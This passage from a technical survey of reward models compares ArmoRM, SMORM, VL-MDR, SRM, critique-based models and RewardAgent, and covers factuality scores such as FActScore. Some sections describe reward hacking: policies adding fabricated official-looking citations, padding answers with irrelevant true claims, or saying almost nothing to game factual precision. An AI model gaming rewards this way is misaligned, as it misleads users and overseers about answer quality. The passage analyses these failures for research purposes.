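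Different readers may also want different weights for the same prompt. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) uses the HelpSteer2 ratings to define various target preferences, then tests how well models adapt to each. A gating network that reads only the prompt can't adjust the weights to suit a particular reader unless the prompt describes that reader.

### How ArmoRM sets the weights

In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), Wang, Xiong and colleagues built ArmoRM in two stages, training the heads first and then the gating network. They started from a Bradley–Terry reward model based on Meta's Llama 3 8B and froze its backbone, so neither stage changed the features.

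The heads predict 19 kinds of rating, called objectives, drawn from eight datasets with about 585,000 examples in total. The objectives include correctness, truthfulness, honesty, verbosity, safety and five qualities of code, including style. No objective measures creativity. The datasets used different scales, so the team converted every rating to a number between 0 and 1. Most examples had ratings for only a few objectives, so the team left the missing ratings out of the loss.

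ArmoRM keeps similar objectives separate, such as correctness from the original HelpSteer dataset and truthfulness from UltraFeedback. People rated correctness and GPT-4 rated truthfulness, following different instructions. The model therefore has several heads for much the same quality, each reflecting a particular group of graders.

With a frozen backbone, training the heads is linear regression, which an ordinary processor can do once the features have been saved. A developer with creativity ratings could add a creativity head with equally little computation. However, that head could only use information already in the features, and it would still score one answer at a time. The truthfulness head is similarly limited because, unlike the factuality model in Fine-Grained RLHF, it is not given documents to check the answer against.

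Most of the 19 scores turned out to be highly correlated with verbosity. NVIDIA could offset this with a negative weight, but ArmoRM's gating weights cannot be negative. The team instead subtracted some of the verbosity score from each of the others:

$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i \, r_{\text{verbose}}$$

They chose each $\lambda_i$ so that the corrected score had zero correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback. With ordinary correlation, the solution is

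$$\lambda_i = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(r_i, r_{\text{verbose}})}{\operatorname{Var}(r_{\text{verbose}})}$$

ArmoRM uses rank correlation, which has no such simple formula, but the idea is the same. Suppose $\lambda$ for helpfulness is 0.4. A long answer that scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.9 for verbosity has its helpfulness score reduced to 0.44. A shorter answer that scores 0.7 and 0.4 is reduced only to 0.54, so it now ranks higher.

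Thorough answers are sometimes longer and more helpful, so subtracting verbosity removes some of the credit they deserve. The correction also makes the correlation with verbosity zero only on average over UltraFeedback, so it may return on other kinds of prompts.

The gating network is a small neural network that receives the backbone's features for the prompt alone. It returns 19 weights $g_i(x)$, none of them negative, that add up to 1. The overall score is the weighted sum

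$$R(x, y) = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x) \, r_i'$$

The team trained the gating network on ten preference datasets with the Bradley–Terry loss. Because the scores fall in a narrow range, the team multiplied the difference between the two overall scores by a factor $\beta$, which started at 100 and changed during training. Without this factor, a difference of 0.01 would mean a preference probability of barely over 50%. Multiplying the difference by 100 raises the probability to about 73%.

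Because the gating network doesn't take the answer as input, a policy can't change the grading standard through how it writes. However, all answers to a prompt get the same weights, so a high style score can still make up for a false claim. The network also learns only from people's overall choices, with no labels showing which qualities mattered. A large weight on truthfulness means that the truthfulness score helped predict those choices on similar prompts, which is useful to know only if the head measures truthfulness.

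ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley–Terry model that supplied its backbone. These overall scores include older test data at half weight, which is why NVIDIA's models score lower here than in the company's own reports.

| Test category | Bradley–Terry, 8B | ArmoRM, 8B | HelpSteer2, 70B | HelpSteer2, 340B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Overall | 83.6 | 89.0 | 86.3 | 89.3 |
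| Chat | 99.4 | 96.9 | 91.3 | 95.8 |
| Chat Hard | 65.1 | 76.8 | 80.3 | 87.1 |
| Safety | 87.8 | 92.2 | 92.8 | 91.5 |
| Reasoning | 86.4 | 97.3 | 90.7 | 93.7 |
| Older test sets | 74.9 | 74.3 | 66.5 | 67.4 |

This is a large gain for an addition to the same backbone that takes so little compute, but the experiment doesn't show what caused it. ArmoRM introduced new ratings, new preference pairs, the verbosity correction and the gating network all at once. For example, 80,000 of the preference pairs came from a dataset of mathematical reasoning steps, which may account for some of the 10.9-point gain in reasoning. Comparing the gating network with fixed weights fitted to the same pairs would have shown how much choosing weights for each prompt contributed.

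### What has happened on the benchmarks since

ArmoRM topped the RewardBench leaderboard at release, according to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), and the 70-billion-parameter INF-ORM later reached 95.0%. ArmoRM had fallen to 24th place by September 2025, according to *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026).

The leaderboard had also become less informative. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top models, higher RewardBench scores had become associated with worse policies after training. Some training data also overlapped with RewardBench prompts, which led the AI company Skywork to remove 4,957 pairs from one of its preference datasets.

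*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test with mostly new prompts. On most prompts, a reward model must pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing yields 25% instead of 50%. Models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. The new benchmark has a separate category for factuality but none for style or creativity.

*AdaJudge* (2026) describes URM, which started from a single-score Skywork model, added heads for separate attributes and learns to combine their scores. URM scored 73.9 on RewardBench 2, and the Skywork model scored 73.1. On factuality, URM scored slightly lower, with 68.8 against 69.9. In this case, adding attribute scores to a good reward model made little difference to how well it ranked answers.

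The leading model in that evaluation, Skywork-Reward-V2, returns a single score. It has 8 billion parameters, like ArmoRM, and scored 84.1 overall and 84.6 on factuality. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports that a version of it trained with 40 million preference pairs averages 96.0 on RM-Bench, another test of choosing the better answer, compared with 69.5 for NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter model.

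Systems that grade against written criteria have since become competitive. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports an average across three benchmarks of 85.6 for Skywork's model and 83.8 for the best rubric-based system in the comparison. Rubrics help most when a prompt contains precise instructions. The rubric method in *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) scored 81.9 on such prompts, compared with 64.1 for Skywork, although Skywork had the higher overall average. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) combined rubric scores with an overall score and programs that check explicit constraints, and beat Skywork-Reward-V2 on RewardBench 2.

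### Training on preferences and ratings together

Preference pairs are plentiful, while careful ratings on several dimensions are scarce. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, proposed using both to train one backbone. Their model, SMORM, has a head $w_S$ for the overall preference and a linear layer $W_M$ for the attribute ratings, and training minimises the sum of the two losses:

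$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(w_S^\top (f_{\text{chosen}} - f_{\text{rejected}})\big) + \lVert W_M^\top f - r \rVert^2$$

Here $f$ stands for the features of an answer. The preference pairs and the rated answers can come from different datasets. Training also changes the backbone, unlike in ArmoRM, so each type of data can affect the features that both kinds of head use.

Zhang and colleagues argue that training the preference head and the attribute heads on a shared backbone helps both. Training on ratings makes the backbone represent differences in correctness or coherence that a win-or-lose label doesn't capture, so the preference head is harder to exploit. Training on preference pairs also helps the backbone distinguish good answers from bad ones, which helps the attribute heads when ratings are few.

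They tested the first claim on prompts from a different dataset than the reward model's training data. They used SMORM to train a 2-billion-parameter policy with PPO and, separately, to select the best of up to 405 answers. A larger reward model, trained on data from the same source as the new prompts, supplied the "gold" score for quality. With SMORM, the gold score kept rising as optimization increased. It fell during PPO with ODIN, which has separate rewards for quality and length, and during best-of-N selection with GRM, which also trains the reward model to generate text.

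SMORM did about as well when only its preference head supplied the reward. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from better features, and developers can get that benefit without choosing any weights. Averaging the scores of two separately trained models, one for preferences and one for attributes, worked worse. In best-of-N selection, the average did worse than the preference model alone because the attribute model was too weak.

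These results are encouraging, but the gold judge is itself a reward model and may make some of the same mistakes as SMORM. With a 7-billion-parameter backbone, the competing methods didn't show clear reward hacking on the new prompts either, although SMORM had higher gold scores.

The team also offers a mathematical explanation. Under certain assumptions, including a positive relation between attribute ratings and preferences, the average attribute score $r_m$ and the preference score $r_s$ satisfy

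$$r_m(x, y) \ge c \, r_s(x, y) - \varepsilon$$

for constants $c$ and $\varepsilon$. A high preference score then guarantees a minimum average across the attributes. The guarantee is rather weak, however. If $c$ is 0.5 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, preference scores of 2.0 and 1.0 guarantee averages of at least 0.8 and 0.3, but the actual averages could be 0.8 and 1.5, which reverses the ranking. The bound also applies only to the average, so an answer can meet it with excellent coherence and poor correctness.

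According to a second theorem, joint training makes both kinds of score more accurate than separate training, given enough data. The theorem assumes that one ideal set of backbone weights serves both tasks, so it doesn't cover cases in which preferences and ratings are best predicted from different features.

The benchmark results support the second claim, that preference pairs help the attribute heads. A model with a 7-billion-parameter backbone, trained only on about 20,000 rated answers, scored 66.0 on RewardBench. Adding 40,000 preference pairs raised the average of its attribute scores to 79.9. Some of this gain comes from having more data, but preference pairs are easy for developers to get.

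Zhang and colleagues also added an ArmoRM-style gating network to an 8-billion-parameter version. In their comparison, it matched ArmoRM's score of 90.4 while using about 20,000 rated answers instead of 585,000. The newer model also differs from ArmoRM in that it started from Llama 3.1 and used a more recent set of preference pairs.

### Choosing which dimensions count

ArmoRM gives every dimension some weight on every prompt. VL-MDR, a reward model for answers about images, instead selects only three of its 21 dimensions for each question. Its dimensions include object counting, object location, common-sense reasoning, emotion and harmful content (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *Learning What Matters*).

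The model has three heads. One reads the image and the question and estimates how relevant each dimension is, and the model keeps the three most relevant. A second head uses the same input to produce an importance value $u_k$ for each dimension. The third scores the answer on every dimension, giving $s_k$. If $m_k$ is 1 for a selected dimension and 0 otherwise, the weights and the overall score are

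$$\alpha_k = \frac{m_k e^{u_k}}{\sum_j m_j e^{u_j}}, \qquad R = \sum_k \alpha_k \, \sigma(s_k)$$

Suppose someone asks how many red cups are on the table, and the model selects counting, location and object attributes with importance values of 2, 1 and 0. The weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. An elegant description of the room adds nothing to the score, because none of the selected dimensions covers it.

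ArmoRM's gating network learned which dimensions mattered from overall preferences, but VL-MDR's training data labels them directly. For each question, three large vision-language models selected the three most relevant dimensions, then chose the better answer on each dimension and overall. Chen and colleagues kept the 321,000 pairs on which all three models matched the original preference label. This makes the labels more consistent but probably also removes many pairs in which good and bad qualities were hard to weigh against each other. Before this filtering, the same answer won overall and on all three dimensions in 64.3% of pairs, so in about a third the separate labels contained information that the overall label did not.

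The team trained several versions on the same 200,000 pairs to find out which parts of the design helped. The table shows their accuracy on VL-RewardBench, which tests whether a model can choose the better of two answers about an image.

| Version | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---:|
| Single score | 64.55 |
| 7 broad dimensions, with labels for each | 67.12 |
| 21 dimensions, without preference labels for each | 68.72 |
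| 21 dimensions with labels, but no selection | 69.77 |
| Full VL-MDR | 70.81 |

Most of the gain over a single score did not depend on preference labels for each dimension. Those labels added about two points, and selecting dimensions added about one. Accuracy was highest with three selected dimensions, but this may partly reflect the training data, which always marked exactly three as relevant.

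Trained on the full dataset, VL-MDR scored 73.06%, about the same as the 72.98% scored by Skywork's single-score model for images. But VL-MDR performed more evenly across the benchmark's three categories, averaging 71.8% compared with 68.8% for Skywork's model. The generative reward model UnifiedReward-Think matched VL-MDR's average but took more than twice as much computing time because it writes out its reasoning.

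VL-MDR's dimensions also suit its inputs unusually well, because the model receives the image with the question. Its counting head, for example, can compare the number of cups given in an answer with the number shown in the image.

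## Side-branch models that write auxiliary features

Most reward models score an answer using only the prompt and the answer. The Structural Reward Model (SRM) also uses five short notes on the answer's meaning, background knowledge, factual accuracy, style and quality. A separate language model, called a side-branch model, writes each note. A final reward model then uses the prompt, answer and notes to produce one overall score. Liu and colleagues presented SRM in November 2025 in the industry track of EMNLP, a conference on language processing.

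SRM produces its separate judgements as text, whereas ArmoRM gives each dimension a score. SRM's final reward model learns from preference pairs how much each judgement should affect the result.

### Five notes on every answer

To choose the branches, Liu and colleagues trained a model on part of their data, looked for answers it misjudged in the rest, and sorted these mistakes by cause. The table shows the fault that each branch addresses, with examples from online shopping.

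| Branch | What its note covers | Example of a fault | Share of faults |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Semantic | The underlying topic and intent | Failing to match "portable charger" with "power bank" | 38.7% |
| Entity | Background on the things mentioned | Missing the properties of graphene fabric | 22.1% |
| Fact-checking | Whether statements agree with known facts | Overstated battery life | 15.4% |
| Quality | Diversity, creativity and repetition | Several similar recommendations | 13.2% |
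| Style | Whether tone and wording suit the prompt | Technical specifications in casual language | 9.8% |

This is a sensible way to choose dimensions for a single product, because the company can see which mistakes are common. A news search engine would probably need a branch for timeliness as well.

In the paper's example of the notes, the prompt asks about the health effects of daily caffeine. The preferred answer describes possible benefits of moderate intake and cites "NIH, 2023". The rejected answer lists heart disease and bone loss as effects of coffee and cites a 1995 study in the "Journal of Old Medicine".

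| Branch | Note on the preferred answer | Note on the rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | Modern research, relevant to the prompt | Outdated study |
| Entity | Coffee lowers cardiovascular risk | Coffee irritates the stomach |
| Fact-checking | Passed | Failed, because the journal retracted the study in 2005 |
| Style | Academic | Academic |
| Quality | No repetition, efficient | No repetition, efficient |

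Without the notes, the reward model scored the rejected answer 0.68 and the preferred answer 0.52. With the notes, it scored the rejected answer 0.32 and the preferred answer 0.91.

The style and quality notes are the same for both answers, so they can't distinguish one answer from the other. The quality note also covers only repetition and efficiency, although this branch is supposed to assess creativity. Both answers are about coffee, but one entity note gives a benefit and the other a drawback. These notes seem to follow each answer's position instead of providing independent background.

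The fact-checking note is more worrying because the Journal of Old Medicine appears to be invented, which would mean there was no study to retract. Liu and colleagues may have made up the example as an illustration. If the branch instead made up the retraction, the final model reached the right verdict partly for a false reason.

### Training the branches and the final model

Liu and colleagues built all five branches from Llama 3 8B using LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. They first needed example notes. For each prompt $p$ and answer $r$, they sampled several candidate notes $a$, and an LLM judge $J$ gave each one a quality score from 0 to 1. They kept the notes that reached a threshold $\tau$:

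$$\mathcal{D} = \{(p, r, a) : J(p, r, a) \ge \tau\}$$

With a threshold of 0.8, for example, candidates that scored 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 would leave only the first. Each branch, with weights $\phi_i$, then learned to write notes like the ones in its own filtered dataset:

$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{(p, r, a) \in \mathcal{D}} \log P_{\phi_i}(a \mid p, r)$$

Once the branches were ready, each wrote a note $t^{(i)}$ on both answers in every preference pair. The team appended the five notes to the prompt and answer:

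$$x = p \oplus r \oplus t^{(1)} \oplus t^{(2)} \oplus \dots \oplus t^{(5)}$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means joining texts end to end. The final reward model scores $x_{\text{chosen}}$ and $x_{\text{rejected}}$, and trains with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

The filter selects notes that the judge rates well, which may not be the notes that best help the final model rank answers. A confident fact check that contains an error will pass if the judge doesn't detect the error. A more direct filter would keep a note only if it made the final model more likely to choose the answer that people preferred.

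Liu and colleagues also don't make clear which judge they used. They describe it as a Llama 3 8B model but label it $o_1$ and link to OpenAI's page for its much stronger o1 model. OpenAI's model could catch many of the branches' factual mistakes, while a Llama 3 8B judge would tend to make the same ones.

The semantic branch also has two descriptions. The main text describes a fine-tuned Llama model that writes a note, while the appendix describes a fine-tuned sentence-BERT, a small model that turns a text into a list of numbers, $E(\cdot)$. The sentence-BERT version outputs a single number, the cosine similarity of $E(p)$ and $E(r)$. Anyone trying to reproduce SRM would have to guess which version produced the results.

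The entity branch looks up related facts in a knowledge graph, a database of things and the relations between them. In the shopping version, new product listings enter the graph every hour. The description of the fact-checker includes no search or database, and its training formula contains only the prompt and the answer, so it probably relies on facts Llama 3 8B learned in training.

### Benchmark results

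Liu and colleagues tested SRM on three benchmarks in which a reward model must choose the better of two answers, so guessing would score 50%. They used the knowledge part of JudgeBench, and IFBench, which tests whether answers follow instructions on matters such as length, format and style. The third, RM-Bench, has a normal setting and a hard one, in which the correct answer is plainer than the incorrect one.

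Their "overall" column mixes two ways of averaging, which makes the gains look larger than they are. The last column below applies their stated rule to every row. It first averages the parts of each benchmark, then averages the three results.

| Reward model | RM-Bench, normal | RM-Bench, hard | JudgeBench | IFBench | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 9.3 | 20.2 | 2.6 | 13.1 | 10.1 |
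| Llama 3 8B Instruct with branches | 75.4 | 39.5 | 59.4 | 65.6 | 60.8 |
| Skywork 8B, single score | 78.0 | 31.8 | 57.8 | 69.2 | 60.6 |
| InternLM2 7B | 72.6 | 19.9 | 56.2 | 64.0 | 55.5 |
| InternLM2 7B with branches | 78.4 | 46.8 | 58.7 | 68.1 | 63.1 |
| InternLM2 20B | 74.4 | 26.1 | 61.7 | 67.2 | 59.7 |
| InternLM2 20B with branches | 79.1 | 47.4 | 59.8 | 69.9 | 64.3 |

The largest improvement, from 9.3% to 75.4% for Llama, is very weak evidence about the effect of the branches. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) reports the same Llama scores, which came from prompting the ordinary chat model to act as a judge without training it as a reward model. A score of 9.3% is far below chance, which suggests that most of the model's outputs contained no usable verdict. Training without the branches would have fixed much of that problem.

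Skywork's single-score model is a better comparison because it is the same size and also from the Llama family. It averages 60.6, against 60.8 for Llama with five branches. This gives no sign that the notes help, but it doesn't prove they are useless, since the two models also differ in training data and in the exact version of Llama.

The InternLM2 results are more encouraging because both models were already trained reward models. With consistent averaging, the branches added 7.7 points to the smaller model and 4.6 to the larger one, while Liu and colleagues report gains of 11.1 and 7.9. Most of the gain comes from the hard setting of RM-Bench. Both models still scored below 50% in that setting, so they chose the more elaborate wrong answer more often than the plain correct one.

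On JudgeBench, the 20B model's score fell from 61.7% to 59.8%. This small drop could be chance, but it could also be because the notes come from 8B models, which probably store less knowledge than the 20B model.

The InternLM2 models with branches also received further training on preference pairs. The benchmark comparison doesn't include the same models trained on the same pairs without the notes, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the notes.

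### Removing one branch at a time

Liu and colleagues also removed each branch in turn. Without the fact-checker, accuracy fell by 13.2 points on RM-Bench, 14.6 on JudgeBench and 12.3 on IFBench. Without the semantic branch, it fell by 9.6, 7.5 and 7.8 points on the same benchmarks. Removing the entity, style or quality branch lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 5.1 points.

These losses are hard to reconcile with the gains. On JudgeBench, adding all five branches raised the 7B model's score by only 2.5 points and slightly lowered the 20B model's, yet removing one of them reportedly lowers the score by 14.6 points. That would leave any of the three models the team might have used at about 45%, which is worse than guessing.

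One likely explanation is that they removed the notes without retraining the final model. A model that has always received five notes may do badly when one is missing, even if it could have learned to do well with four. The large loss on IFBench fits this explanation, since fact-checking shouldn't matter much for word counts and formatting. The experiment suggests the trained model depends heavily on the fact-checking note, but it doesn't measure how much accuracy the branch adds.

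None of the three benchmarks measures creativity, and IFBench covers style only as one of several kinds of instruction, so the smaller losses don't mean that style and creativity hardly matter.

### The industrial test

The best evidence for SRM comes from a private test by Liu and colleagues. They collected 1.8 million preference-labelled examples in areas such as mathematics, code, factual knowledge and creative writing. They then trained the same 20-billion-parameter policy once with a plain reward model and once with SRM, and tested both versions on about 150,000 other examples. In each cell, the first percentage is for the plain reward model and the second is for SRM.

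| Measure | DPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Accuracy | 78.1 → 81.6 | 81.7 → 84.0 | 82.2 → 84.4 |
| Factual knowledge | 78.8 → 81.9 | 80.6 → 82.1 | 80.6 → 82.4 |
| Hallucination (lower is better) | 14.5 → 8.6 | 15.1 → 8.8 | 13.7 → 8.2 |
| Creativity | 75.2 → 79.5 | 77.8 → 81.7 | 78.5 → 82.8 |
| Complex reasoning | 61.2 → 67.5 | 62.7 → 68.9 | 62.9 → 68.4 |

SRM did better on every measure with every algorithm, and the hallucination rate fell by about 40%. The test was large enough that these results are unlikely to be due to chance.

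It is less clear which branches caused the improvements. Liu and colleagues attribute the fall in hallucination to the fact-checker and the rise in creativity partly to the quality branch, but they didn't train policies without those branches. Complex reasoning improved more than creativity did, although SRM has no branch for reasoning, so the improvements could simply come from SRM scoring answers better in general.

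The creativity result is also hard to interpret because Liu and colleagues don't explain what counted as a creative answer. If their graders mainly looked for repetition, the focus of the quality note in the caffeine example, the four-point gain could mean that the writing was less repetitive but no more original.

### How much time the notes take

Liu and colleagues timed SRM against a plain reward model and a generative one. The table gives seconds per 1,000 examples.

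| Reward model | Public data | Industrial data |
|---|---:|---:|
| Plain | 18.7 | 21.3 |
| SRM | 22.8 | 25.4 |
| Generative | 92.5 | 106.1 |

The SRM paper attributes the model's speed to the branches and the final reward model all being able to run at the same time. The five branches can run in parallel, but the final model has to wait for their output, which is part of its input. The branches also generate text one token at a time, which is what makes generative reward models slow.

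The times are still possible if the notes are short. For 1,000 answers, the branches write 5,000 notes, and SRM took 4.1 seconds longer than the plain model on public data. At 20 tokens per note, the branches would have to produce about 24,000 tokens per second, which several processors in parallel could manage. In that case, the table shows how long a user waits but greatly understates the total computation, because five 8B models have to process every answer before the final model does.

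Memory is less of a problem because all five branches are LoRA versions of Llama 3 8B. A server can keep one copy of the base model and add the small set of weights for each branch.

### One written critique instead of five notes

Earlier reward models used a single written critique in much the same way. In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024), Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues had a language model write a short paragraph on each answer's helpfulness, correctness and other qualities. They then trained a reward model on the answers with these critiques appended. The input is almost identical to SRM's apart from the number of notes.

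They tested critiques from six language models, using only 5,000 preference pairs for training. GPT-4 Turbo's critiques raised the average RewardBench score by 16 points for a reward model built on Llama 2 7B and by 14 points for one built on a 35-billion-parameter Cohere model. Matching the 5,000 pairs with GPT-4 Turbo's critiques took more than 200,000 pairs without critiques, so each pair with critiques was worth at least 40 without them. Each pair with critiques from Cohere's Command R+ was worth about 18.

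Poor critiques from the small Llama 2 7B chat model lowered the Llama-based reward model's accuracy from 60% to 39% on safety and from 55% to 43% on reasoning. Even good critiques didn't help much when the reward model started from a language model already trained on a lot of preference data. On reasoning, that version scored 90% without critiques and 87% with critiques from GPT-4 Turbo.

With Command R+ as the critic, the advantage had also mostly disappeared by 200,000 pairs. Critiques therefore seem most useful when preference data is scarce. This makes SRM's industrial result somewhat surprising, because Liu and colleagues had 1.8 million examples and their branches were small models. Five specialised notes may be more useful than one general critique, but nobody has compared the two on the same data.

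A reward model can also write its own critique. Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, gave one language model two outputs, the usual one for text and a head for the score. They trained it in three steps:

1. The model learned to write critiques by imitating those of Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger model.
2. It wrote new critiques of all the training answers, and these replaced the larger model's.
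3. It learned to score answers from its own critiques, while continuing to practise writing them.

The critiques raised average accuracy on RewardBench by 4.65 points for an 8B reward model and 5.84 for a 70B one. The benefit was smaller when the reward models selected the best of 16 answers. The win rate of the selected answers rose by 1.84 percentage points for the 8B model and 0.89 for the 70B model.

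When Ankner and colleagues skipped the second step and trained the scores on the larger model's critiques, the 8B model's accuracy fell by 5.60 points, more than the critiques had added. The larger model's critiques were presumably better, but the reward model would not have them as input in use.

SRM handles this correctly because its final model trains on notes from the finished branches. But the same finding weakens one of Liu and colleagues' main arguments for SRM, that developers can improve each branch separately. If a new fact-checker writes differently from the old one, the final model may get worse at scoring answers until developers retrain it, even if the new notes are more accurate.

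In *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, the model writes critiques, a filter like SRM's keeps the good ones, and the model is then trained jointly on critique writing and scoring.

More recent work has turned to whether critiques give the right reasons. For *EnGRICH* (2026), GPT-5.5 converted people's written feedback on two answers into a checklist of three to seven points. The test then matches each point with at most one claim in a reward model's critique and computes

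$$F1 = \frac{2M}{a + h}$$

where $M$ is the total strength of the matches, $a$ the number of claims in the critique and $h$ the number of points on the human checklist. A critique with five claims, three of which fully match a checklist of four, gets 6/9, or about 0.67. Padding the critique with more claims lowers the score unless they match something.

*EnGRICH* uses this measure to compare several ways of training generative reward models, including the method from *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), whose judge summarises its reasons before choosing an answer. The same test would suit SRM well and could show, for instance, whether the quality branch identifies what readers liked about a story.

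### Checks that return numbers

An auxiliary feature can also be a number. The system that Peng and colleagues built, RewardAgent, adds the results of separate checks to an ordinary reward model's score:

$$r(x, y) = \lambda \, r_{\text{RM}}(x, y) + \sum_{i \in A_x} w_i \, a_i(x, y)$$

Here $r_{\text{RM}}$ is ArmoRM's overall score, $a_i$ is the result of check $i$, and $A_x$ is the set of checks that a language model, called the router, selects as relevant to prompt $x$. Peng and colleagues set $\lambda$ and every $w_i$ to 1.

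There are two checks. The factual check finds a point where the two answers disagree, looks for evidence about it, and scores both answers. The instruction check lists requirements such as a word limit, writes a short program to test each one, and returns the share of requirements the answer meets. A program can count exactly the words that a reward model would have to estimate.

In one experiment, Peng and colleagues replaced each check with a simpler step, a direct score from a language model. The table shows the GPT-4o mini version's results on the same benchmarks as SRM. Every pair counts equally in the IFBench results here.

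| Version | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | IFBench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both checks | 73.1 | 68.2 | 75.5 |
| Simple score instead of the factual check | 54.0 | 52.9 | 73.6 |
| Simple score instead of the instruction check | 74.7 | 66.2 | 60.4 |
| Simple scores instead of both | 55.4 | 58.8 | 58.8 |

Replacing the factual check lowers scores by 15 to 19 points on the two benchmarks that test facts but by only 1.9 on IFBench, which tests instruction following. Replacing the instruction check lowers the IFBench score much more than the factual scores. These results are much stronger evidence that the features measure separate qualities than SRM's, where removing the fact-checker lowered all scores by about the same amount.

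The checks also improved policies. Peng and colleagues used DPO to train a 7-billion-parameter policy on its own answers, with a reward model choosing the best and worst of eight for each prompt. With ArmoRM, the policy's accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 54.8% to 51.6%. With a Llama-based RewardAgent, accuracy rose to 55.3%. On IFEval, which tests instruction-following, the policy's score rose from 43.3% to 52.7% with ArmoRM and to 58.2% with RewardAgent.

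With equal weights, the factual check influences the total much more than ArmoRM does, because ArmoRM's scores are very close together. Suppose ArmoRM gives two answers 0.15 and 0.14, while the factual check gives them 0.8 and 0.9. The totals are 0.95 and 1.04, so the second answer ranks higher. In practice, the checks probably determine most rankings, and ArmoRM breaks ties.

The system can also lose accuracy by running the wrong check. The Llama-based version scored 52.9% on JudgeBench, but 73.1% when Peng and colleagues made it run only the factual check.

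Using Google search instead of GPT-4o mini's memory lowered the overall score from 72.5% to 70.3%, perhaps because some results were irrelevant. Finding and using evidence for individual claims is a large part of scoring factual accuracy. *OpenReward* (2025) gives the reward model more control over this by letting it choose a tool, read the result as text, and decide whether to use another tool or give its verdict. Evidence from a tool can therefore be either text that the reward model reads or a number added to a total score.

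### Choosing between text and numbers

A head on a shared model produces a number with almost no extra computation, while a note takes many steps to write and lengthens the final model's input. Liu and colleagues list the length of the combined text among SRM's limitations. This difference in computation matters less if the number comes from a search or from a language model's reasoning, since most of the computation then happens before the numbers or notes are combined.

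A note is more useful than a score to an engineer investigating a bad answer. "Battery life is 10 hours, not 20" identifies the error, while a factual score of 0.3 only indicates that there is one. But when scores are combined in a weighted sum, anyone can calculate exactly how much each one contributed. Reading a note doesn't show how it affected the final score, so separate tests are needed to determine whether SRM's notes account for that score.

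Errors also affect the overall score differently. In a fixed weighted sum, if accuracy has a weight of 0.5 and a faulty check returns 0.2 instead of 0.8, the score drops by 0.3. The effect of a false "verification failed" in a note has no such limit, and could outweigh everything else in the input. But a capable final model may learn to ignore a note that conflicts with the answer and the other notes, which a fixed sum can't do.

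Having five branches may help SRM correct errors this way less than one might expect, because all five come from Llama 3 8B. If that model learned something false, the error could appear in both the entity note and the fact check, and the final model would receive two sources that seem to agree.

Training a policy makes such errors more serious, because the policy can learn to cause them. A fact-checker that relies on memory may accept an official-looking citation like "NIH, 2023" that it cannot look up. If such citations raise scores, the policy will learn to add them, whether or not the sources exist. A numeric check based on memory would have the same weakness, but a developer could limit the damage by lowering its weight. To reduce the influence of a note, they would have to retrain the final model.

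A developer could also have each branch write a note and then give a score. The scores would go into a weighted sum, and engineers would read the notes when something went wrong. This would keep each branch's influence visible and adjustable, but the final model could no longer use details in the notes, such as which of several claims was false.

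## Scoring factual accuracy

Programs that score factual accuracy usually split an answer into claims, look for evidence on each one, and calculate the share that the evidence supports. A policy trained to raise this share may learn to make fewer mistakes, but it may also learn to add true statements the user didn't ask for, or to say very little. Many reward designs since 2025 try to prevent these shortcuts, with mixed success.

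### From claims to a score

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, set the pattern with a test of biographies. A language model breaks each biography into atomic facts, short statements that contain one piece of information each. For every fact, the program retrieves passages from Wikipedia, and a language model decides whether they support it. If an answer contains $T$ claims and the program finds support for $S$ of them, its factual precision is

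$$P = \frac{S}{T}$$

Claims are a finer unit than sentences, which the factuality model in Fine-Grained RLHF scored. In 2023, ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

FActScore works best on biographies, which consist almost entirely of checkable facts. Other answers also contain advice, opinions and comparisons, and FActScore tries to verify those too. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, changed the first step so that it extracts only verifiable claims, meaning statements about a specific event or state of affairs. VeriScore also searches Google instead of Wikipedia, and it adds a measure of recall:

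$$R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K}, 1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2 P R_K}{P + R_K}$$

Here $K$ is the number of supported claims an answer needs for full recall. Song and colleagues set it to the median number of claims that models make in answers to the same kind of prompt.

### Padding and saying almost nothing

Suppose someone asks for a biography of a little-known garden designer, and the policy's answer makes eight claims, six of which the evidence supports. The policy could add 12 true statements about gardening in general, or cut the answer to the single claim that the person designed gardens.

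| Answer | Supported claims | Precision | $F_1@20$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| With 12 true but irrelevant claims | 18 of 20 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| One safe claim | 1 of 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The padded answer still contains both errors, yet its precision rises from 0.75 to 0.90. The one-claim answer gets a perfect score. Recall fixes the problem with the one-claim answer but rewards padding even more, because $K$ counts supported claims regardless of their subject.

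Both shortcuts occur in practice. In an early experiment, researchers at Meta asked a policy who Leon Wildes was. It answered that he was an immigration attorney and that it had few details about his work, then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law.

### Rewarding detail and relevance

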